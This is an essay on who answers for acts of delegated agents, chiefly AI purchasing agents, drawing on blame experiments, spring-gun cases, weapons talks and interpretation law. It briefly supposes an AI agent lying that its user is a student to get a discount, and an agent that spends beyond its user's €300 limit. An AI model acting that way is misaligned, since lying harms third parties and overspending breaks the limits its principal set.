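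If people answered only for what they had explicitly told an agent to do, they would benefit from giving vague instructions. "Buy below €300" leaves the agent little discretion, but an agent told to "get me to Lisbon as cheaply as you can" might falsely claim that the traveller is a student to get a discount. The traveller might be pleased with the fare and never ask how the agent got it.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied how people assign blame after delegation. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, five each, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the two receivers. A could also let B choose. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

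When A chose the unfair split directly, the receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose it, they took 3.96 points from B and only 1.31 from A. The players seem to have expected this, since 56% of A players delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning A an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for dividing fairly and 4.73 for dividing unfairly.

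In a further version, A could delegate to a computerised die with a known 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, the receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. So A avoided about a third of the punishment by delegating to a die, which could not itself deserve punishment.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring each player's responsibility by how much their move raises the probability of the unfair outcome. In the main version, that probability was about 39% before A moved, based on how often players actually chose each option, and 40% once A had delegated. If B then made the unfair choice, it rose to 100%. The measure would thus give A only about 2% of the responsibility and B the rest, but about a quarter of the points that receivers took from the two players came from A. When A left the choice to a die, the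 measure would hold A fully responsible, because Bartling and Fischbacher assume that chance cannot be responsible for anything, but the receivers punished A less than that would imply. Overall, the measure predicted punishment better than theories based only on outcomes or intentions.

An AI agent appears to have some discretion, as B did, but like the die it cannot be punished. If people blame it as they blamed B, most of the blame will fall on the agent rather than on anyone who can be punished. That is a good reason to make the principal or the provider legally answerable, regardless of whom onlookers blame.

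The experiments do not establish how much liability would help, because neither team tested a legal rule and the sums were small. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people were more cooperative when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group may lose its money if its members contribute too little. In the die task, people were tempted to lie for gain, which is closer to haggling over a fare than to saving for a common fund.

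### Paying and doing

One objection is that paying for an act is different from doing it. The courier's company pays the cyclist, but nobody thinks its directors were driving the van. A theory about who should pay therefore doesn't seem to answer the original question of when an agent's act is the principal's own.

Defenders can reply that this is intended, because people mostly ask whose act something was when they want somebody to compensate the victim, explain what happened and stop it happening again. A principal can do all of that for an act that was not hers. *Moral Entanglement*, an essay on vicarious responsibility, distinguishes accepting fault from taking on obligations and fulfilling them. A parent who is not to blame for what a child did may still be required to do something about it. The traveller could likewise put things right with the airline without conceding that she did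 anything wrong.

The reply is convincing when an agent injures an outsider, but less so when it makes a contract, because contracts create rights as well as duties. The company that pays for the courier's accident acquires nothing from the cyclist. If the traveller merely answers for a purchase that was not hers, it is unclear why she should be entitled to the seat. Defenders of this view have to borrow a rule of attribution from the tool view or from agency law to explain why the airline owes her a flight. Their position therefore works better as an addition to those views than as a replacement for them.

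### Who should pay for each ticket

In case A the traveller pays €280 for a ticket she wanted, and there is no loss to allocate.

Case C suits this position best. The traveller did not want the ticket and the agent made no mistake, but she could have prevented the purchase with one message. Nobody else could have prevented it as easily, so she should bear the cost. A theorist of liability can hold this without claiming that she still intended to go to Lisbon.

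The airline could probably have avoided the loss in case B most easily, since it knew more about its own strike than anyone and could have warned buyers or stopped selling. A rule requiring it to refund cancelled flights would make it bear the loss. Without such a rule, the traveller bears the loss unless the provider of her software was careless. A provider that serves millions of users can check for strikes much more easily than each of them can, though a court might hesitate to call a simple fare-watching program defective for not doing so.

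In case D, the airline used a risky agent of its own, which offered a €3 ticket. The airline should normally bear the cost of its mistake, since it could have blocked absurdly low prices. But Ayres and Balkin's rule against gaining an advantage by substituting software for a person also applies to the buyer. If a court would not let a human buyer keep a fare that was obviously wrong, the traveller should not keep it just because her program did not detect the error.

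In case E, the airline charged an ordinary price and could not have known about the €300 limit, so the traveller should be liable to it for the €310. The provider could very easily have prevented the overspending by making the program check the price against her limit before it paid. It should therefore reimburse her, at least for the extra €10 if she uses the ticket. This position does not settle whether she or anyone else bought the ticket.

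## Some acts need a fresh human decision

On the last of the five positions, some acts are justified only if a human judges the facts at the time. Rules about who pays take effect only after somebody has suffered a loss. That may be enough when the loss is a plane ticket, but compensation cannot bring back a person whom a machine has killed. This position covers fewer acts than the others, and its defenders have to say which acts and why.

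### Spring guns

A spring gun can do exactly what its owner intended if someone enters, but courts have still condemned its use. Edward and Bertha Briney, the defendants in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), owned a farmhouse where nobody had lived for years. After a decade of break-ins, they fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it at Bertha's suggestion to hit an intruder's legs. Five weeks later, Marvin Katko came to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot tore away much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the judgment.

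The court relied on a rule that an owner may not do with a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a bottle thief had they been in the bedroom, so they could not leave a gun there to do it. The court also quoted the US Supreme Court's earlier remark that such an injury is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". The shot therefore counted as the Brineys' own, although they were miles away and Katko himself had pulled the wire. But their decision five weeks earlier gave them no defence, because under the rule the justification for shooting depends on who actually comes through the door.

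Justice Larson, dissenting, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone, since they said they had only wanted to frighten intruders away. Their intention would matter on the conditional-intention view too. But Edward Briney could not explain why he had loaded the gun and aimed it where a person would be standing.

The rule in *Katko* does not by itself require a fresh decision, because an owner whose spring gun happened to hit a murderer would have a defence even though the gun would also have shot a child. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply that rule to criminal cases, because under it liability "depends upon fortuitous results". Don Ceballos had found pry marks on his garage door and mounted a loaded pistol behind it the next day. Two days later, while he was out, an unarmed sixteen-year-old forced the lock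 and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. On appeal, he argued that he could have shot a burglar if he had been at home. The court said he would have lost even under the *Katko* rule, since the boy and a friend were the only people there and the burglary threatened nobody's life.

The court pointed out that a person on the spot may realise there is no need to shoot, whereas deadly devices "are without mercy or discretion". They also endanger children, firefighters and police officers. An owner who decides in advance also loses the law's allowance for reasonable mistakes. A householder who shoots an intruder because he reasonably but wrongly believes his life is in danger may have a defence. If he sets a gun to fire automatically, he has a defence only if the danger was real. This seems fair, because he never formed any belief about that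 particular intruder.

Iowa later made it a crime to set a spring gun that can seriously injure a person, even if the gun never goes off (Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps*, 2017).

In these cases, an act can be a person's own without being justified, as the shot was Briney's own act but his advance judgement could not make it lawful. In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) considers what *Katko* implies for robot guards. A robot that could tell a frightened child from an armed attacker would have some of the discretion that the California judges found missing. So the spring-gun cases do not settle whether the law requires a human's judgement or would accept a machine's if it were good enough.

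### Acts that nobody else can perform

An advance instruction cannot make some acts the principal's own. Under section 3.04(3) of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent who performs a non-delegable act has not performed it for the principal. If the traveller's assistant votes in her place without any right to do so, she has not voted. This differs from the unlawful shot, which still counts as the owner's act.

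Whether an act can be delegated depends on the law that governs it. British voters, for example, may appoint a proxy for a parliamentary election, but American voters generally may not. English law is stricter about wills. Under the Wills Act 1837, another person may sign a will for the testator only in his presence and at his direction.

However, a personal decision need not be a fresh one. The law stops other people from deciding a person's will or vote for her, but it lets her decide them in advance. A will takes effect after its author has died. A voter who ranks the candidates is in effect leaving an instruction to count her vote for her second choice if her first drops out. Officials carry out that instruction later, in circumstances she could not have known about, and people still regard the vote as hers.

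Consent to sex has to be personal and fresh. In *R v JA* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held by six votes to three that nobody can consent in advance to sexual activity while they are unconscious. The majority reasoned that a person must be able to ask their partner to stop at any point, which they cannot do while unconscious.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. But a company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and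 contest the result. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision, and only if she asks. That is tolerable for a loan, because a bank can reverse a refusal, but it could not have undone Katko's injury.

An organisation cannot easily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding an employee at the end of the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

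### Weapons that select their own targets

The case for a fresh human decision is strongest when the act is killing. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He thought that if a truly autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who did not control its choice, and pointless to blame the machine, which cannot suffer punishment. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are not fully responsible for what they do.

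The comparison also suggests a reply, since a commander who sends children into battle deserves blame for sending them, even if he cannot predict whom they will shoot. Likewise, even if there is a responsibility gap for what an unpredictable weapon does, the commander is still responsible for releasing it, just as whoever lets Matthias's robot pet run around near a child is responsible for doing so. Sparrow's argument also seems weaker when a weapon reliably does what its commander expects.

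Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions for such control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

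Neither condition requires anyone to approve each act. Briney's gun comes close to meeting the tracing condition, because he knew what a shotgun could do and could not reasonably deny responsibility for it. But it fails the tracking condition, because it responds only to the door's movement, whether or not the person opening it is dangerous. A weapon whose operator approves every shot can also fail, if the operator doesn't know why the system marked something as a target.

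On this account, an advance instruction could be enough if the machine responded to everything that mattered, but in war a great deal matters. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and that advantage may change within minutes. Such a comparison is difficult to put into a description of a target.

Governments have debated for more than a decade how much of this judgement people can exercise beforehand. In 2025 the chair of the UN talks in Geneva asked states whether it could come "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The experts' draft that December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and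 engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can fit this definition even if an operator has set the target's parameters.

The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than a human decision before every attack. States could achieve this largely by setting limits beforehand on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks. The draft also included ways to deactivate a weapon in time, and a safeguard against systems that significantly change their own mission parameters without human intervention. Such limits make the weapon more likely to act in circumstances its commander had in mind.

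The experts agreed on a final report in early September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it selects among them. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that people have already identified, such as a particular formation. A commander may give either kind of order in advance, but an order to attack one convoy leaves less undecided than an order to attack any tank in a valley.

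Turkey stated its understanding that the report did not require constant direct human control and did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human had already authorised. Russia argued the following week that states should choose their own forms of control, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, but regretted that the final report no longer referred to predictability and explainability. This matters here because a commander can judge an attack in advance only if he can predict roughly what the weapon will do.

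The talks ended in November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger text. They have accepted that complying with the law requires human judgement, but not that somebody must exercise it afresh before each attack.

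### Calm decisions and tired ones

People who decide at the time may decide badly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because a machine feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. A commander who sets the machine's limits at a desk, with a lawyer's advice, also has time to think that a soldier under fire lacks. Sometimes a person has no time to decide, and a car's automatic brakes would be useless if they had to wait for the driver's approval.

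A person asked for a fresh decision may also just accept the machine's judgment. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system near the Iraqi border misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the jet.

These are good reasons not to require a fresh decision everywhere, but an early decision is not always a calm one. Edward Briney admitted that he had acted "because I was mad and tired of being tormented", and he set his gun three days after the latest break-in. Even a calm person cannot take account of facts that do not exist yet. It is often better for a rule made in advance to set the most that anyone may do, and for a person on the spot to be able to decide to do less. A person who can stop the machine in time keeps the chance to hold fire, which the California judges worried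 about losing.

Another objection is that people who must approve everything stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. This does not prove that they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The share of harmful requests they approved would be a more important figure.

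In another Anthropic study from 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead, stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, provided they are watching and the harm is not instant.

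People heed some warnings more than others. In a 2013 study of web browsers, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, but fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, which may explain some of the difference. If so, an agent that asks about every trivial step teaches its user to ignore the requests that matter. This is a serious objection to requiring human approval for everything, but a weaker one to requiring it only for a small class of acts.

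### Which acts belong in the class

An act needs a fresh human decision when a mistake would do someone serious, irreversible harm, no advance instruction could settle whether the act would be justified, and a person asked at the time could judge this better than the agent. Shooting an intruder meets this test when the agent is a gun fired by a tripwire. Refusing a loan usually does not, because the bank can reverse the decision. Emergency braking does not either, because the driver would react too slowly.

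This class of acts may shrink as machines improve, since the test compares their judgement with a person's. Some people think a machine should never decide to kill, however well it judges. They need a further argument, usually that being killed by calculation violates a person's dignity. Consent to sex also needs separate treatment, because the person must be willing at the time, and an agent's good judgement can't substitute for that.

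None of the five ticket purchases meets the test, so this position leaves the question of whose act they were to the other four positions. Case A raises no difficulty. In cases B and D, a person at the keyboard might have noticed the airline strike or the mistaken price, but the only possible loss is money, which somebody can repay. In case C, a message asking whether the traveller still wanted to go would have saved her €280. That is a good reason to choose an agent that asks, but she was free to choose one that doesn't, and she was mostly risking her own money. In case E, the agent should also have asked, but that follows from the limit she set and needs no special rule about fresh decisions.

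## Whether an instruction reaches cases its giver did not foresee

In case B, the words "below €300" cover a ticket that the traveller would probably not have wanted. She never thought about strikes, so she made no decision about them. Someone therefore has to interpret her instruction, and all five positions depend on that interpretation at some point.

An agency lawyer needs to know what the agent "reasonably understands" her to want. A philosopher who relies on conditional intention needs to know whether she intended to buy the ticket only if the flight would leave, or simply took for granted that it would. On the tool view the ticket is hers either way, but whether article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law protects her depends partly on what she should have expected, which in turn depends on what she told her agent to do. A theorist of liability can call the software careless only by comparing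 what it did with what she asked for. Even someone who requires a fresh human decision has to work out whether her earlier decision already covered the strike.

There are three main ways to read the instruction:

- On the literal reading, it covers whatever its words describe. The fare was €280, so the agent was right to buy.
- On the purposive reading, it covers what serves the aim behind it. A ticket for a flight that stays on the ground does not get her to Lisbon.
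- On the predictive reading, it covers whatever she would have approved if the agent had asked. The answer depends on her plans, her budget and her attitude to risk.

### What a plain order leaves unsaid

In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), the German-American jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who hands a servant money and says, "Fetch some soupmeat." The servant has to work out that the money is for the meat and not a present, that he should go to the usual butcher or somewhere convenient, and that he should buy the kind of meat the household normally puts in soup. He should also pay a fair price, bring back the change and not keep the meat. Lieber counted eight such points. If the housekeeper had spelled them all out, he argued, each would have needed further explanation, and she would never have finished.

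English lawyers tried to put every relevant detail in legal records, but still left some out. When a boiler exploded on a Thames steamboat in 1838 and killed a fireman, the coroner's jury recorded the death in great detail, including the half-bushel of hot cinders. The Court of Queen's Bench still found the record defective, partly because it did not state when the boiler had exploded.

Even a number can need interpreting. In *Smith v Wilson* (1832), an English court took "thousand" in the lease of a rabbit warren to mean 1,200, because that was how local people counted rabbits. It is similarly unclear whether the traveller's €300 includes a suitcase.

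Since no agent can follow the words alone, the literal reading is defensible only in a more modest form, in which the agent follows the words unless it is sure that the giver meant something else. In *From the Bottom Up*, the legal scholar Greenawalt (1997) imagines a housekeeper whose employer has left a note telling him to buy the soupmeat on Monday. He usually shops on Tuesday and she often mixes up her days, so he thinks it 55% likely that she meant Tuesday. Greenawalt suggests that he might still do best to go on Monday, because she was responsible for stating the day correctly and will more easily forgive him for following a mistaken note than for wrongly correcting an accurate one. If he were confident that she had made a mistake, he should go on Tuesday.

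It is hard to say how confident the recipient of an instruction must be that its giver would want an exception. A parent who tells a child to stay in his room for fifteen minutes does not want him to stay there if a bear has pushed in the window. Greenawalt points out that once we make an exception for the bear, there is no clear point at which to stop making exceptions.

### Meant but never thought of

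In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines being told, "Shew the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. Most people would accept the objection even if the speaker had not thought of dice at all.

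Someone who asks another adult to teach the children a game can mean to exclude gambling with dice even if he has not thought about it. What a person means seems not to depend on what passes through his mind as he speaks. He cannot have had a list of every unsuitable game in mind, because the list would have no end. Wittgenstein suggests that someone's concept of a game is completely expressed in the examples and explanations he could give, and that a signpost is "in order" if it fulfils its purpose in normal circumstances. The speaker relied on his listener to know that adults do not normally teach other people's children to gamble, and this shared understanding ruled out dice without his having to think about them. The philosopher Scott Soames makes a related point about law in *Interpreting Legal Texts* (2023), arguing that what a text conveys often goes well beyond the literal meaning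 of its sentences.

But a later objection sometimes adds to an instruction instead of reporting what the speaker meant by it. In another of Greenawalt's examples, a basketball team is three points ahead with 24 seconds left, and the coach says, "Don't shoot." A player then finds herself unguarded under the basket, with a shot she nearly always makes. If someone had asked about such shots beforehand, the coach might have explained her instruction by saying that she meant those too, or that of course she didn't. But she might also have said that she hadn't been thinking of easy shots, and then decided whether to allow them, which would have added to her instruction.

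The purposive and predictive readings give different answers here. If the strike makes cancellation almost certain, the traveller can fairly say, "I didn't mean that sort of ticket," because people who ask for a ticket to Lisbon mean one that will take them there. If the risk is only 20%, she probably has to think about it. Wittgenstein remarks that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. Similarly, if the traveller decides that a 20% risk is acceptable and a 30% risk is not, she has drawn a new boundary.

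An agent would also find it hard to guess where she would draw the line. Suppose the airline does not refund cancelled flights and no other cheap fare will come up later. If the trip is worth €300 to her, a €280 ticket is a good buy only if the risk of cancellation is below about 7%. If the trip is worth €600, she could accept a risk of up to about 53%. The agent cannot tell which is true from her price limit, because people often set a limit below what a trip is worth to them in the hope of a bargain.

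Soames rejects the predictive reading in *Toward a Theory of Legal Interpretation*, where he denies that a law's content is what the lawmakers would have stipulated had they known all the relevant facts. That seems right, but an agent might still have good reason to act on a prediction of what its principal would have stipulated. Greenawalt distinguishes what an instruction means from how to carry it out faithfully. He thinks a good subordinate may take account of wishes the giver never expressed, though they usually carry less weight than those she did express.

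The purposive reading is also difficult to apply, because a person usually has several purposes, some broader than others. The traveller wants to be in Lisbon in June, perhaps because she wants some sun, and an agent that served only that broader aim might send her to Málaga. It is therefore safer to use a purpose to justify doing less than the words allow than to justify doing more.

### Unforeseen circumstances in trust law

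Greenawalt also discusses a longer version of the soupmeat story, by the legal scholar William Eskridge, in which the employer is away for months. The butcher's shop burns down, so the housekeeper goes to another. The employer writes that she is worried about the children's cholesterol, and he switches from beef to chicken. Then the city introduces rationing, and he stops buying meat altogether. Greenawalt thinks the housekeeper is still carrying out the instruction when he changes shops, and keeps to its spirit when he buys chicken. Under rationing, Greenawalt thinks it is better to say the instruction has lost its force, but he finds no sharp line between these stages.

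Courts have had to draw such lines for trusts. In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to trustees, who manage it for others on her terms, often long after her death. Two doctrines let a court change those terms when circumstances change.

Deviation mainly concerns the means of achieving the settlor's purpose. The newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911, forbade his trustees to sell their shares in the company that published the New York *World*. By 1931 the paper was losing so much money that it threatened the rest of the trust, and a New York court allowed a sale. The court reasoned that his main purpose must have been to provide an income for his family.

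Under the traditional test, which *Trust Termination and Modification* (1986) sets out, the existing term had to be impairing the trust's purpose or usefulness because of a change that the settlor could not reasonably have anticipated. A modern Massachusetts statute, *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, is more generous. It requires only that the settlor did not anticipate the circumstances and that a change will further the trust's purposes. The court must then follow her "probable intent" as far as practicable. The difference would matter to the traveller, who did not anticipate a strike but could have, since airline strikes are fairly common. (European payment law also looks to reasonable expectations when it lets people reclaim some unexpectedly large direct debits.)

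The other doctrine, cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible"), applies only to charitable trusts and lets a court replace a purpose that has failed. In *Jackson v Phillips* (1867), a man had left money to turn public opinion against slavery, which the United States had since abolished. A Massachusetts court approved a plan to spend the money on helping formerly enslaved people. Deviation and cy-près can overlap. According to a commentary on JD Supra, it is hard to identify any practical difference between them when a court lifts an investment restriction that is undermining a charity.

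*Trust Modification or Termination for Unanticipated Circumstances* (Newman, 2012) examines the threshold for a court to intervene, which can be high. Beryl Buck left oil shares to benefit the needy and other good causes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. After her death in 1975, the fund grew from around $10 million to more than $300 million, and the foundation that distributed it asked to spend some in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if it could have done more good elsewhere.

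Buck might well have agreed to the change, but under these doctrines a court uses a settlor's probable wishes to choose a remedy only after it finds that changed circumstances have put her terms at odds with her purposes. By analogy, an agent could justifiably depart from the traveller's words because of the strike, but not on a hunch that she would rather fly in the morning.

Trustees also usually cannot make these changes themselves and must apply to a court, unless an emergency leaves them no time. The court decides in place of a settlor who is probably dead. The traveller is alive and has a phone, so an agent that can message her should ask what she wants instead of trying to reconstruct it.

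### How well relatives predict

If an agent does have to guess, the accuracy of its guesses matters a great deal. The best evidence about people comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who were mostly close relatives. The patients said whether they would want particular treatments in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. A coin toss would be right about half the time if the choice were simply to accept or refuse. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

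In 2007 the same researchers compared surrogates' predictions with the single rule that patients want treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. Both were correct in about 78% of the scenarios where a comparison was possible. So knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule that treated all patients alike.

Written instructions may help less than one would expect. In a 2001 trial with 401 patients aged 65 or over, Peter Ditto and colleagues showed some surrogates the patient's written directive and had some of them also discuss it with the patient. Neither step made the surrogates' predictions of the patient's wishes more accurate. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in the same year that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. A cautious assistant might similarly assume that the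 traveller is cautious.

### How well language models predict

In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model and had it predict each person's answers to questions from a large social survey. Its predictions matched the person's real answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. With only demographic information about each person, it did 71% as well.

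Later results were less encouraging. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people with their "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed information helped the models predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

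An agent that cannot predict an answer can often ask for it. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a trigger does not determine what an agent should do, because the agent must still choose between acting, asking, waiting and holding back. The paper is purely theoretical, but UserBench, a 2025 test by Cheng Qian and colleagues, measured how well models ask. Models made travel arrangements for simulated users who revealed their preferences only gradually. On average, the models' answers met all the user's wishes only about 20% of the time, and even the best models discovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking.

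Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed important details from programming tasks and found that models had trouble telling the incomplete instructions from complete ones. When the models asked for the missing details, their performance improved by up to 74%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Anthropic reported in 2026 that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it, though this does not show that it asked at the right moments.

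None of these studies measures exactly the skill case B requires. If 95 of every 100 cheap fares are ordinary, an agent that always follows the traveller's words will do what she wants about 95% of the time and still buy every strike ticket. Its average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle the other five.

### A correct guess is not consent

Even if an agent always guessed correctly, one could object that a correct guess is not consent. In *Mohr v Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on it instead. The operation was successful, but Minnesota's Supreme Court held that he had needed her consent, because there was no emergency. Proof that she would have agreed would presumably not have helped him.

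The usual reply is that a principal can consent to the guessing. If the traveller tells her agent to use its judgement about unusual fares, she has approved a way of deciding, though not any particular purchase. Many patients seem willing to give this kind of consent. In a study published in 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues asked two groups of hospital patients what should happen if they could no longer decide about resuscitation themselves. They found that 71% of one group and 78% of the other preferred to leave the decision to their family and doctor, even if it went against their own stated wishes.

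People differ, however, in how much guessing they will authorise. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway their doctors and relatives should have to override their advance directives if doing so seemed to be in the patient's best interests. 39% would allow none, 31% would allow complete leeway, and the rest were in between. An agent therefore cannot assume that its user has authorised it to guess, but it could ask her when she sets it up.

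The objection is also weaker when the agent uses its guess only to hold back. In case E the agent spends more than the traveller allowed, so it needs her consent. In case B it would only decline to buy, and it doesn't need her consent to leave her money unspent. An agent that is too cautious will miss fares she wanted. But the agent can reasonably decline the strike ticket, and send her a message, on weaker evidence than it would need to exceed her limit.

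### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about what the reading is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* points out that how good a method is depends on its purpose. If the question is whose act the purchase was, the purposive reading seems best, because it is limited to what the traveller conveyed when she gave the instruction. It excludes a ticket that will almost certainly not get her to Lisbon, but allows one with a modest risk of cancellation. If the question is what the agent should do next, a prediction may help, but asking her is better when there is time.

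An experiment could settle much of the rest. Researchers could collect standing instructions from real users and present the users' agents with unusual situations that still meet the stated conditions. They would ask the users what they wanted before telling them what the agents had done. They could then compare agents that predict the user's answer, agents that follow the instruction literally, and agents that ask first, counting missed bargains as well as unwanted purchases. They could also record the users' wording. "I didn't mean that" would suggest that the instruction had already excluded the purchase, while "Let me think about it" would suggest that it had not.

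## Whether an old instruction still speaks for the person who gave it

In case C, the traveller's instruction was clear, and the agent bought exactly what she had described. But by then she had dropped the trip, so the instruction was out of date.

The later self may not always be the right one to decide, even though she has to use the ticket or lose the money. People sometimes give instructions because they distrust their later selves, like a gambler who asks a casino to turn him away however much he pleads. Others lose the ability to decide, and then the only considered decision anyone can find is an old one.

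### Telling the agent

Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority whenever she likes, even if she has agreed not to. If the traveller promised her assistant that he would book all her flights for a year and dismisses him in March, she may owe him compensation, but he no longer has authority to book them.

A revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so the assistant in case C still has authority to buy. The principal's later wishes override her earlier ones, but she has to communicate them.

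When principals wrote to their agents by post, a revocation could take weeks to arrive. Cancelling an instruction to a piece of software takes seconds, so the usual problem now is that people forget the instruction exists. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) used payment card records for ten popular services and found that cancellations jumped when customers' cards were replaced, because customers then had to act to keep their subscriptions. Many had evidently been paying for something they would not have chosen again. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a person still wants what she once asked for, especially if the instruction is old and nothing has reminded her of it. An expiry date limits the damage, but the agent may still act on an unwanted instruction until that date.

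### Promising not to change one's mind

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he asks to be released. Under the Restatement, his plea would have revoked the earlier order. The crew's best defence for keeping him tied would have been that the song had left him unable to make decisions.

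In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century who expects to inherit large estates and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks her to revoke the document as only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke it.

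Parfit thinks the wife might well feel bound to the young man she married, and feel that the older man cannot release her. He uses the language of successive selves to describe how much a person has changed, not to claim that anybody has literally died. The nobleman had not inherited the land when he signed, so if the older man were literally someone else, the younger one would have been giving away another person's property. His plan is easier to defend if they are the same man and a man may limit his own later choices.

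Agency law would not have helped him do that. An ordinary agent ordered to hand over the land would have had to stop if the nobleman, when older, told him to. The nobleman therefore needed a document that gave his wife a veto. DeMott concludes that agency cannot protect people from their future selves. An agent acts under the principal's control for as long as the relationship lasts, and only the present principal can exercise that control.

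The Restatement recognises some powers that their creator cannot revoke, but these protect someone other than the creator. Suppose the traveller borrows €5,000 and, in return, gives the lender the power to sell her shares if she misses a payment. This is a "power given as security" under section 3.12. Unless they have agreed otherwise, she cannot cancel it, even if the shares are rising, and it survives her loss of capacity. It also survives her death if the debt does. It ends when the debt is repaid. The lender holds the power for its own benefit, so it is not acting as her agent when it sells the shares.

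So the traveller can bind her future self to a lender but not to her own earlier plans. The difference makes sense because the lender relied on the power when giving her money, whereas nobody else has grounds for complaint when she drops a plan that concerned only herself.

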